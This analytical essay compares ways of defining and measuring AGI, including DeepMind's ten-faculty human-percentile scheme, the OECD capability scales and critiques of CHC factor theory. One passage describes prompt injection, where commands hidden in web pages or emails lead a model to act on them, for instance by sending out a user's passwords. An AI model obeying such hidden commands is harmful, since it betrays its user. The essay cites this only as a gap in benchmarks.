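Many definitions cover only cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework (2023) says physical ability makes a system more general but doesn't require it. Its successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), is also built around a taxonomy of human cognition, while the OECD has separate scales for robotics. People can reasonably disagree, though, about whether recognising a face or keeping a beat is cognitive.

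*if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* suggests a more practical boundary. It calls a system "strong AGI" if it can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" if it reasons at a human level but may lack perception or long-term memory. Strong AGI needs sight because most software displays text and buttons on a screen, and it needs hearing for calls and videos, but it doesn't need touch or smell. This boundary fits the 2025 list better than the one between minds and sensors, and it explains why the list includes using a mouse. It doesn't explain why humming along to a drumbeat should earn a point, or why a tenth of the score should depend on speed.

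## Schemes that rate by human samples or expert judgement

Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass marks in their 2025 definition themselves, basing some on human scores and choosing round numbers for others. Google DeepMind proposes giving a large sample of people the same tasks as an AI system and reporting how many of them the system beats. The OECD (2025) asked experts to describe five levels of each ability and judge which one AI has reached.

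Google DeepMind's scheme comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Ryan Burnell and 12 colleagues published in March 2026. They argue that earlier efforts, including the 2025 definition, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

### The ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. The first eight in the table are basic building blocks. The last two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require a system to use several faculties together.

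| Faculty | What it is | Some of the abilities it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting information from the senses | Recognising objects, locating sounds, understanding text |
| Generation | Producing outputs | Speech, code, control of a robot's body, tool use |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing unexpected changes |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning from rewards, by watching others, or through practice |
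| Memory | Keeping and retrieving information over time | World knowledge, past events, remembering to do something later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Directing thought and action towards a goal | Planning, suppressing habits, switching tasks, working memory |
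| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular area | Fluid reasoning, algorithms, intuitive physics |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Theory of mind, cooperation, negotiation |

The list draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. This evidence can reveal abilities that factor analysis misses. For example, Burnell and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which people with amnesia learned and retained a new skill despite their poor memory for facts and events. That suggests two kinds of memory. Factor analysis of healthy people's scores might not separate them if people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

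The taxonomy therefore has separate faculties for attention, which is not a broad ability in CHC theory, and metacognition. It also includes abilities in which adults barely differ, such as detecting edges and colours.

The disadvantage is that Burnell and colleagues arrived at ten faculties by judging how to divide up a very large literature, whereas anyone with the test scores can repeat a factor analysis and see whether the same factors appear. They call the list a starting point and acknowledge that the faculties overlap. For example, psychologists often count the control of attention as an executive function, and knowing one's own limits could count as world knowledge.

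Learning and memory are especially hard to separate. Burnell and colleagues suggest looking at how a system fails. It has a learning problem if it can recall old facts but can't update them, and a memory problem if it learns something and later loses it.

Working memory, general knowledge and mathematics each have a whole domain in the 2025 definition, but are only parts of faculties in Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy. Social ability is a whole faculty in the taxonomy, while the 2025 definition covers it with a two-point test of theory of mind and a few scattered items. The taxonomy includes control of a body under generation, though it doesn't cover touch or smell in detail. It also treats text as a separate sense for machines. People read with their eyes or fingers, while a language model receives text directly, so Burnell and colleagues require only that the model understand a passage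 at least as well as a person who reads it.

Speed isn't a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues still want testers to measure it on every kind of task, since a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

### From tasks to a percentile

The evaluation has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty as far as possible, range from easy to hard for people, and come in several formats so that a quirk of one format doesn't decide the result. The developers should keep the tasks private so that no model can train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results.

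Next, testers give the same tasks to people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, a lower standard than the "well-educated adult" of the 2025 definition. They don't specify a country or language, though either could change the results.

In the last stage, testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentiles make up its cognitive profile.

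Here is an invented example for attention. Five hundred adults and one AI system take three tests, each marked out of 100:

| Test | People's average | Standard deviation | System's score | System's distance from the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find rare errors in a long log | 70 | 10 | 85 | +1.5 |
| Solve problems that contain irrelevant text | 80 | 8 | 72 | −1.0 |
| Notice that the instructions have changed | 60 | 15 | 75 | +1.0 |

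The system's average distance is +0.5. The testers calculate the same average for each of the 500 people and find that 370 of them are below +0.5, which puts the system at the 74th percentile for attention.

A score of +0.5 on a single test would beat only about 69% of people, if scores follow a bell curve. The percentile for the average is higher because few people are unusually good at all three tests, so people's averages are closer together than their scores on any one test. Testers therefore need the same people to take all the tests for a faculty, and can't get the right percentile by averaging the system's percentiles on the three tests.

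The 74th percentile also hides the system's weakness at ignoring irrelevant text, where its score of −1.0 is worse than about 84% of people's. Google DeepMind's scheme does not add the faculties together, but strengths can still make up for weaknesses within each one.

Burnell and colleagues would also allow methods other than the simple average. They think item response theory, of which the WJ V's Rasch model is a simple version, might be more robust.

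Whatever the method, they want testers to report how uncertain each rating is. Poor prompts, tests that don't isolate the faculty being measured, and random variation in a model's answers can all distort the rating. If repeated runs of the invented system gave averages between +0.3 and +0.7, its percentile would range from about 65 to 82. A profile without such a range could make two equally good systems look different.

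### Why there is no total

Burnell and colleagues don't propose a way to combine the ten percentiles. Averaging them wouldn't fit their view that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence if it lags behind people in even one faculty, which in effect sets a minimum for every faculty.

They describe three possible results. A system below the human median in one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses". One above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want to scrutinize that last result further before drawing conclusions.

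By the first description, most people have significant cognitive weaknesses. Half of the sample is below the median on any given faculty, so people are below it on five of the ten on average. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten, and about one in 100,000 is at the 99th percentile or higher on all ten. The middle result is therefore a demanding standard of generality, and a sample of a few thousand people would almost certainly include no one who meets the highest.

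### Tools

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools and modules, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. Results for a model alone also wouldn't show what users get.

They also do not distinguish between short-term and long-term memory, because those are mechanisms of human brains and may not exist in machines. They would instead measure how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. Under these rules, notes that a product keeps for itself should count as memory. The 2025 definition leaves unclear whether they do.

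A drawback of this approach is that a model's rating depends on its harness. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses show how large the effect can be.

Some tools also defeat the purpose of a test. A system that looks up historical events online shows that it can search, not that it remembers them. Burnell and colleagues leave testers to decide this case by case, but say that people in the human sample should at least get the same tools as the system. That makes the comparison fair, but if both sides can search, the test still compares their ability to search rather than their memory.

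### The Kaggle competition

Good tests already exist for some faculties, such as problem solving and perception, but many are public, so models may have trained on them. To fill the largest gaps in testing, Google DeepMind ran a competition with Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests. Burnell and Kelly announced it in March 2026 and gave entrants a month to design tests in five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes came to $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in every track and $25,000 for each of four overall winners.

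*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that one of the overall winners was GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that another winning entry was obviously written by an AI, but it doesn't name the entry or give evidence. Even if the complaint is right, the test could still be good. It matters more whether the judges checked that the winning tests measure the faculties they are meant to measure.

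Turn Bench won a prize in the executive functions track. One of its two designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In its farming games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku put five days into a farm that it could no longer finish in time, and kept building even after calling this "a critical mistake".

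The battle games are a simplified version of Pokémon. The player has three creatures and must find out which opponents each one is good against. Qwen3-30B, an open model, found an excellent match on its third turn but then spent turns rechecking worse matches. It didn't commit to a plan until around turn 13, when the game reversed which creatures were effective, and it didn't explore again after that.

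All five people who tried the games found them easy, in sharp contrast to the models, but five testers are too few to establish a human distribution. To limit costs, zxsimon, the designer, had the program award a win in the farming games as soon as a model switched to the right strategy. Models that switched correctly almost always went on to win, but the score doesn't test whether they would stick to the new strategy. zxsimon concedes that the games don't closely resemble real work and don't check whether results hold up under different prompts.

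Lothian entered the same track with a test of planning, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026). Models had to assign employees to shifts, and a conventional program calculated the best possible schedule for comparison. The average score fell from 81.5 out of 100 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The ranking changed too:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
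|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

GPT-5.4 beat Claude by 32 points on medium problems and lost by 16 on large ones. A percentile for planning would therefore depend heavily on the problem sizes testers chose. The scores also measure models against a perfect schedule rather than against people, so computing a percentile would require a human sample.

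Metacognition raises a different difficulty, because testers have to find out how confident a model is. The obvious method is to ask, which *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) did in several ways with eight models and 69 people. On one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the number of New York subway stations as 472 and put its confidence at 10 out of 100. Its confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well across that task, with a rank correlation of 0.55. On another task, it reported a confidence of 100 for 11 of 12 facts and 95 for the other, whether or not its answers were right. A tester who used only the first task would rate its metacognition far higher than one who used only the second.

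zxsimon suggests using bets instead. Suppose a right answer wins $10, a wrong one loses $30 and declining to answer costs nothing. A player who cares only about the average payoff should answer when the chance of being right is above 75%, because that is where 10 × 0.75 equals 30 × 0.25. By varying the stakes, a tester can work out a model's confidence from its choices. The method assumes that the model is trying to maximise its winnings, which is hard to check.

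### Profiles published since

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a profile of any real system across the ten faculties, and the three profiles in its paper are hypothetical. In November 2026 it released another benchmark, which *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) describes as a test of reliability with 544 prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that it checks whether models get simple, everyday questions right every time and not just once. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly would still make at least one mistake in ten attempts about 10% of the time. The benchmark addresses this random variation, which Burnell and colleagues worry about, but it doesn't produce a cognitive profile.

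*AwarenessBench* (2026) compares language models with three groups of people on 13 cognitive functions. Models outperformed all three groups on nine of them, but even the leading models lagged behind people in metacognition and self-awareness. The gap between the best and worst scores averaged 45 points among models and only nine among the human groups. Averaging within each group hides differences between its members, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that people vary less than models. Calculating a model's percentile among people would also require individual scores.

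### Problems with human samples

People can know test questions in advance, just as models can. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) gave 473 adults in the UK and the US a well-known test of whether people resist tempting wrong answers. One question of this type is what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. (The answer is second, not first.) Depending on the question, 41% to 75% of participants had already seen it, so the researchers had to estimate statistically how everyone would have scored if they hadn't seen the questions before. On a less familiar test, only 5% to 32% had seen each question. Keeping tasks private, as Google DeepMind recommends, would help with both people and models.

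Reusing data from earlier studies is cheaper than recruiting people. *CogBattery* (2026) does this by comparing 54 models with the human results from each task's original study. The comparison can show whether models make the same errors as people, but it can't be used to calculate a faculty percentile. The participants in one study usually weren't in the others, so nobody can work out how a person who did well on one task would have done on the rest.

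A human baseline can also mean very different things. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2. That shows the puzzles are fair, but it doesn't show that a typical person would score 100%. Suppose ten people try each puzzle and each has an even chance of solving it. About 99% of the puzzles will have at least two solvers, even though the average person solves only half of them.

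Percentiles can be misleading when almost everyone does equally well or equally badly. If 95% of adults get at least 98 right on a test with 100 photographs of household objects, a system that gets 97 right is in the bottom 5%, though it recognises nearly everything. On a contest mathematics test where 95% of adults score zero, a system that solves one problem out of 50 is ahead of 95% of them. Google DeepMind's taxonomy includes many abilities that nearly all adults have, so testers would need to publish raw scores as well as percentiles.

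### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators to help governments compare AI with human abilities. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The nine scales cover language; problem solving; creativity; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; object manipulation; and robotic intelligence. The last two scales cover physical abilities that the 2025 definition leaves out.

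Each OECD scale has five levels. Level 1 is for things AI has long been able to do, and level 5 is for systems that can replicate every aspect of the human ability. A system reaches a level only if it "consistently and reliably" has most of the abilities described there, so a system that sometimes does what level 4 describes but often fails stays at level 3.

Experts assign the levels using whatever evidence is available. CADE Project's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* lists formal tests, benchmark results and expert judgement among the sources. This lets the scales cover abilities that have few good benchmarks, such as working alongside people in an unfamiliar building. It also makes the ratings hard to reproduce, because two panels could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a system has "most" of a level.

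The ratings describe the best AI of November 2024. Four scales (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) were at level 3, and the other five were at level 2. These ratings predate GPT-5 by nine months and GPT-6 Astra by almost two years, so they are of little use for judging current systems. The OECD released the indicators as a beta version and plans to refine them.

The nine ratings average 2.4, but that number means very little because the levels are only ranked, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as big as the step from 4 to 5.

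The ratings also don't measure the generality of any one system. The OECD considers narrow programs, language models, social agents and robots together, and rates the leading systems in each area. If a chatbot reached level 5 for language and a robot reached level 5 for manipulation, both scales would show human-level performance, even though the chatbot couldn't pick up a cup. This approach is reasonable for a government that wants to know which human abilities machines can match, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a particular system is an AGI.

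### Linking abilities to jobs

An earlier scheme, in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2021), used abilities to study work. Tolan and colleagues took 14 abilities from research on humans, animals and machines. They linked 59 kinds of work task to the abilities each needs, and linked the abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. The abilities include visual processing, navigation, planning, communication, emotion and self-control, and metacognition.

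The abilities link benchmarks to jobs. Few benchmarks resemble a nurse's daily work, but many test communication or memory, which nurses need. An occupation gets a higher exposure score if it relies on abilities that AI researchers are working on intensively. Tolan and colleagues measured that research activity, not how well systems performed, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can do the job. They found that AI might affect some occupations that earlier waves of automation had not.

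*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) takes a similar approach with 18 capabilities. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much each test item required each capability. Their ratings did not agree reliably for "attention and inhibitory control" and "prospective memory" (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both. They merged the remaining 16 into eight groups because many capabilities tended to be needed for the same items.

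Google DeepMind's taxonomy includes both of the dropped capabilities, and attention is one of its ten faculties. Human psychologists might agree with each other more than two language models do. But if raters can't tell how much attention a task needs, testers will struggle to build tasks that isolate it.

### Comparing the three kinds of rating

Three different ratings of the same system could all be correct. Suppose a system scores 84% on a reading test. If the pass mark is 86%, the system gets no credit. If the average person scores 78%, the system might be at the 70th percentile. An expert might put it at level 3, because it reads clean text well but misunderstands long, badly organised documents.

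A pass mark is useful for deciding whether a system is good enough for a purpose, provided that someone can justify the mark. It is easy to apply and stays the same when the human population changes. However, a mark such as 90% may be unrelated to what people can do.

A human sample gives the comparison a factual basis, but the comparison's value depends on the people sampled and the tasks chosen. A system at the 60th percentile among adults who finished secondary school could be well below the median among lawyers, and the percentile doesn't show whether either group is good enough to draft a contract. Percentiles also can't measure further progress once a system beats everyone in the sample.

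Experts who assign levels can consider failures that no existing test covers, which matters most for creativity, social interaction and robotics. But the levels are coarse, so AI could improve for years without leaving level 3. Outsiders also can't check a rating by rerunning a test.

Google DeepMind's method would provide the most direct evidence for the claim that an AI system is as capable as people in every area. It is also the most expensive of the three, since it needs private tests for ten faculties and a large group of people to take them.

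## Whether factors found in human differences can describe a machine

Giving people and an AI system the same test shows which of them scores higher, but not whether the test measures the same ability in both. "Working memory" and "fluid reasoning" are names for patterns in how people differ, and a machine may have nothing that corresponds to them.

### Abilities that everyone shares

Factor analysis can find an ability only if people differ in it, so it works poorly on tests that almost everyone passes. Suppose 1,000 adults take two very easy tests, and two people fail each one. The correlation between the tests is about zero if different people fail them, about 0.5 if one person fails both, and 1 if the same two people fail both. Whether the analyst finds a factor therefore depends on one or two people, who may have failed only because they were tired.

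IQ tests don't check whether people can tell an instruction they have been given from one that merely appears in a text they are working on, because nearly everyone can. For example, an adult asked to correct the spelling in a letter that includes the sentence "Stop reading and give your wallet to the nearest stranger" will correct the spelling without obeying the sentence.

Language models are much less reliable at this. Attackers exploit the weakness by hiding commands in web pages or emails that a model will read, which is called prompt injection. The 2025 definition has no task for it either, so a system could score 100% and still obey a command hidden in an email to send out its user's passwords.

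Hendrycks and colleagues fill some of these gaps by hand. One of their common sense questions is what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. For full marks in visual perception, a system must also score above 85% on IntPhys 2, which tests whether it can tell if an animated scene is physically possible. These are sensible additions, but CHC theory gave no guidance on what to add. Researchers have to think of the missing abilities themselves, and the easiest to think of are those that current models are known to lack.

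### From differences between people to one mind

*The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom, 2009) explains why a finding about differences between people may mean nothing for an individual. If genes accounted for 80% of the variation in height, that wouldn't mean they produced 160 of a tall person's 200 centimetres. If an epidemic killed everyone else, the survivor would still have genes and a height, but there would be no variation left to explain. Likewise, if g accounts for 30% of the variance in vocabulary scores, it doesn't follow that 30% of anyone's vocabulary comes from g.

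A relationship can even have opposite signs between people and within each person. In one of Borsboom's hypothetical examples, coffee makes every person more neurotic, yet the people who drink the most coffee are the least neurotic. The same could happen with AI models. The table shows the accuracy and response time of three invented models, each at two settings.

| Model | Quick setting | Slow setting |
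|---|---|---|
| A | 40% in 8 seconds | 50% in 16 seconds |
| B | 60% in 4 seconds | 70% in 8 seconds |
| C | 80% in 2 seconds | 90% in 4 seconds |

At either setting, the faster models are more accurate, but each model becomes less accurate when it answers faster. An analyst who saw only one setting might find a single factor behind speed and reasoning, and wrongly conclude that making model A faster would improve its reasoning.

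Simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, which Borsboom describes, show how far the two kinds of structure can differ. The researchers simulated people whose scores varied over time and gave each person a different factor structure, with between one and four factors. A single factor was enough to describe the differences between these people, although most of them individually had more than one. In a later simulation, people's scores on the shared factor had low, and in some cases negative, correlations with the scores calculated from their own data over time.

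This can happen because differences between people depend partly on their average levels, while a person's own factor structure describes only their ups and downs around their average. The reverse inference also fails, because even if one factor explained every individual's ups and downs, the differences between individuals could have a much more complicated structure.

The inference would be safe if the tests related to the underlying abilities in the same way in every person, and if people's average scores differed only because their abilities did. A complete match would also require the statistics of many people at one time to equal those of one person over a long time. If 20% of people had an IQ above 115, each person would then have to score above 115 on 20% of occasions, which is absurd.

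Even experts find it hard to distinguish the two levels. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of g, wrote in 1998 that "g is not a mental or cognitive process". But as Borsboom points out, Jensen later spoke in interviews as if a person's g helped cause their success at work.

In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) returns to a stronger claim he made with Mellenbergh and Van Heerden in 2003, that differences in an underlying variable such as intelligence may cause differences in test scores between people without the variable having a causal role within any individual. Weinberger replied in 2015 that if such a variable is a cause at all, it must act within individuals. Weinberger's view still doesn't justify inferring mental structure from human factors. If calling working memory a cause of test scores is a claim about individuals, data on differences between people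 can't support it without strong extra assumptions.

This shows that the main evidence for CHC theory can't settle whether people have the structure it describes. Anyone who uses the taxonomy to describe how a machine works must infer the structure of an individual mind from differences between people and then assume that the machine shares it.

Researchers can study an individual model more directly than an individual person. They could shorten its context window, disable some of its weights or go back to an earlier stage of its training, and record which abilities decline together. The results would be evidence about that model's structure that doesn't depend on human data.

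### Which machines to count

The results of a factor analysis also depend on who takes the tests. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5 in the general population, and scores follow bell curves. Among people who score above 130 on one of the tests, the correlation is only about 0.19, because they differ much less on that test. An analyst who tested only gifted people might treat two related abilities as nearly separate.

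These factors also depend on culture. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports an argument by the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan and others that IQ tests reflect current cultural values and environmental conditions. Children now learn programming and calculus, which would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but Lupyan doesn't think this necessarily makes them more intelligent than adults were then. The 2025 definition gives 20 of its 100 points to literacy and mathematics, but no factor for reading and writing could have appeared in a society without writing.

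The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo argues in *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) that this problem is worse for machines. People form a natural population, but a machine can be anything someone decides to build, so a pattern found in one collection of machines needn't hold in another. He would rather base measurement on properties of the tasks, such as how complex a solution has to be, than on an examinee's rank in a population.

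The correlation between two abilities can depend heavily on which models are tested. Suppose each model scores either 80 or 40 in each of two subjects, mathematics and history. Half of the generalists score 80 in both subjects, and the other half score 40 in both. Half of the specialists score 80 in mathematics and 40 in history, and the other half score the reverse. The correlation between the subjects is then the share of generalists minus the share of specialists.

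| Generalists | Specialists | Correlation between mathematics and history |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.8 |

The models' abilities stay the same from one row to the next. An analyst could report a strong general factor or none at all just by changing which models to include.

Psychologists can match a human sample to a census, but researchers have no agreed way to count models. An analyst might include one version from each company, or every modified copy anyone has released. A model with a million users might count the same as one with none. Many models also share training data, and developers train some models on the output of others, so 100 models may provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated people.

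Factor analyses of benchmark scores often find a strong general factor among language models. But Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which AI abilities correlated highly with the amount of computation used in training, so the factor may partly reflect how much developers spent.

### The same score for different reasons

Measurement invariance means that a test relates to an ability in the same way in two groups. If it holds, people with equal ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics test with long word problems in English would probably not be invariant between native speakers and recent immigrants. An immigrant may score lower than a native speaker who is equally good at mathematics, because the test also measures English.

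Psychologists usually check invariance with a simple model:

expected score = baseline + slope × ability

The baseline is the expected score of someone with average ability, and the slope is how many points each extra unit of ability adds. Researchers first check that the tests form the same factors in both groups, then that the slopes match, and then that the baselines match.

Suppose that on a number series test, people have a baseline of 50 and a slope of 10 for each standard deviation of ability, while a group of models trained on thousands of similar puzzles has a baseline of 70 and a slope of 4. A score of 70 puts a person two standard deviations above average, in roughly the top 2%. The same score from one of the models means only that its ability is average for that group. To estimate actual baselines and slopes, researchers would need to give several tests to many models, so they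 would again have to decide which models to count.

The published ratings of GPT-4 suggest that at least one test doesn't measure the same thing in people and models. The 2025 definition gives one point for tasks such as finding the missing letter in "do_r" and counting the letter r in "raspberry". Hendrycks and colleagues relate these tasks to reading decoding, the CHC narrow ability of recognising written words. GPT-4 scored zero on them, but two out of three for reading comprehension and three out of three for writing.

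That would be a very strange profile in a person, because someone who can't recognise letters will usually struggle to read or write an essay. It makes sense for a model that receives text in chunks of several letters. The letter tasks mostly test whether the model has learned how each chunk is spelled, which it doesn't need in order to understand the text.

Working memory for text raises a similar problem. In one task, the system has to repeat a short list of words and numbers. A person who has just heard such a list must hold it in mind, but a language model still has the list in its context window when it answers, like a person reading it from a page. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory for text, which shows that they can find and rearrange items in a text, but not how much they could hold in mind without it.

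The most direct tests of measurement invariance in language models concern personality rather than ability. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. When the researchers prompted models to play different personalities, the answers also didn't separate into the five factors usually found in people. A personality score from such answers can't have its usual meaning. But a tendency to agree with everything doesn't help solve problems such as number series, so this is only indirect evidence about ability tests.

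Work by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues is closer to the abilities in CHC theory. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), they gave models and people simple visual puzzles and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the puzzles were given as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial patterns instead of the intended concept more often than people's did. For example, in a puzzle about which shape is on top, a model might find that picking the colour with the highest code number happens to work.

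The models were much less accurate when they received the puzzles as images, yet many of the rules they gave still captured the right idea. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate the models' reasoning in text and underestimate it in images. The rule a model gives may not be the one it used, so this evidence isn't conclusive. But it shows why a percentile on Raven's matrices, worth up to four points in the 2025 definition, could mean different things for a person and a model.

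In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes performance, which is what a person or machine does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. A system can have the competence and still fail because of an unrelated limit, such as poor eyesight. Firestone recommends putting similar limits on humans and machines to make comparisons fairer, and animal researchers use controls for much the same purpose. On this view, a model that solves a puzzle from a description but not from a picture has a problem with vision, and its low score on the picture version is poor evidence about its reasoning.

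Sühr and colleagues go further in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025). They argue that treating a model's score on a human test as a measurement of a human-like trait is a basic error, because psychologists designed and calibrated the test for people. In their view, anyone who interprets the score that way should first show that the test is valid for AI.

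This is a strong objection to giving a chatbot an IQ, but it matters much less for tasks that people value in themselves. An accurate meeting transcript is useful whether or not the system that produced it has human-like auditory processing. Replacing human tests with AI-specific ones wouldn't remove the problem, since developers would still have to decide which systems to validate the new tests on.

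### An audit of AGI definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, an audit from June 2026, asks how well different kinds of AGI definition would work as public standards. It rates one example of each kind on five questions:

- Could independent people run a test and agree on the result?
- Does the definition require breadth?
- Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
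- Is the standard of comparison precise?
- Will the rule still mean the same thing in later years?

| Kind of definition | Example | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Precise comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | A composite of common claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing most valuable work | OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
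| Levels of capability | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching a human profile | The 2025 definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills efficiently | ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

In the audit, the 2025 definition ties with ARC-AGI for the most high ratings, but its high rating for testability comes with a warning. Others can repeat the procedures of standardised human tests, but that doesn't establish that the tests measure the same property in machines. Nobody has shown that a score means the same thing for systems with different designs, or that comparisons are fair when systems differ in memory, tools and prompts.

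Even with that warning, the rating seems too high. The audit awards it because the 2025 definition inherits standardised procedures, but its graders choose many of their own questions and often have no numerical pass mark. The high rating for precise comparison is also doubtful. The audit treats the well-educated adult as a standard backed by population norms, but Hendrycks and colleagues give no norms for most tasks and use different human standards for different tasks. Both ratings would fit the WJ V better than the 2025 definition.

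One person chose the audit's definitions, wrote its criteria and assigned its ratings. The audit acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree, so its account of the missing evidence is more useful than its ratings.

### Disputes over CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence". They refer readers to two 2019 papers for the theory's strengths and limitations, Wasserman's *Deconstructing CHC* and Canivez and Youngstrom's *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*. They don't discuss what those limitations might mean for the AGI Score.

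One of Canivez and Youngstrom's main complaints is that psychologists learn little from scores for broad abilities once they have taken g into account. Suppose a working memory score is the sum of two tests. In each test, g accounts for 49% of the variance, the part of working memory that is independent of g accounts for 9%, and the remaining 42% is specific to the test or measurement error. In the sum, g accounts for 62% of the variance and the independent part of working memory for only 11%, so a psychologist who treated the score as a measure of working memory would mostly be measuring g.

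This may not apply to machines, since GPT-5's abilities are much less even than most people's. But if human data barely separate the broad abilities, the data only weakly support treating ten abilities as distinct and weighting them equally.

The number of broad abilities can change the result considerably. Carroll's own model had eight. The next table regroups the published ratings under those eight headings and weights the headings equally. The regrouping is approximate, partly because Carroll's model has no broad ability for school mathematics, which the table counts as crystallised ability.

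| Carroll's broad ability | Matching parts of the 2025 definition | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Crystallised | General knowledge, literacy, mathematics | 60% | 97% |
| Memory and learning | Working memory, long-term memory storage | 10% | 20% |
| Visual perception | Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory perception | Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
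| Retrieval | Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Cognitive speed | Searching, comparing, reading, writing, arithmetic | 60% | 60% |
| Reaction speed | The other five speed tasks | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | | **21%** | **48%** |

Under Carroll's version of the taxonomy, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 48%, although none of its ratings change. Its three strongest domains make up an eighth of the total instead of three tenths, and speed makes up a quarter instead of a tenth. Someone who prefers Carroll's version could defend 48% about as well as Hendrycks and colleagues can defend 57%.

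Psychologists also disagree about whether g has a single cause. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that it needn't have one. For example, the mind might have 100 small, independent elements that vary in quality from person to person, and each test might draw on a random 60 of them. Any two tests would then share 36 elements on average, so they would correlate at about 36 ÷ 60, or 0.6. A factor analysis of many such tests would find a strong general factor, even though no element is involved in all of them.

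Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) later proposed that the correlations arise during development, as abilities that start out independent help each other grow. For example, a child with a good vocabulary learns more from books, the new knowledge makes reasoning easier, and better reasoning helps the child learn more words. An AI model might not show this pattern, since developers can add an ability such as speech recognition without improving the rest.

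The AGI Score doesn't depend on this dispute because it leaves g out. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine, though, with overall intelligence as its horsepower. An engine has its horsepower whether or not other engines exist. But if Thomson was right, g summarises how tests overlap across a population and isn't a quantity inside any one mind.

### If the taxonomy is only a checklist

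The best reply to these objections is that the 2025 definition needs a list of things people can do, not a theory of how machines do them. Driving examiners can justify testing parking, sign reading and emergency stops without a factor analysis of drivers, and a self-driving car could pass the test without parking the way a person does. People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so a list of their abilities is a reasonable place to start.

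Hendrycks and colleagues take some care to avoid stronger claims. They weight the domains equally because they don't know how important each ability is in machines. They also treat Raven's matrices only as a test of abstract induction, although many people interpret the puzzles as an indicator of a system's overall intelligence. No taxonomy derived from machines is as well tested as CHC theory, and one built from today's models might not fit next year's.

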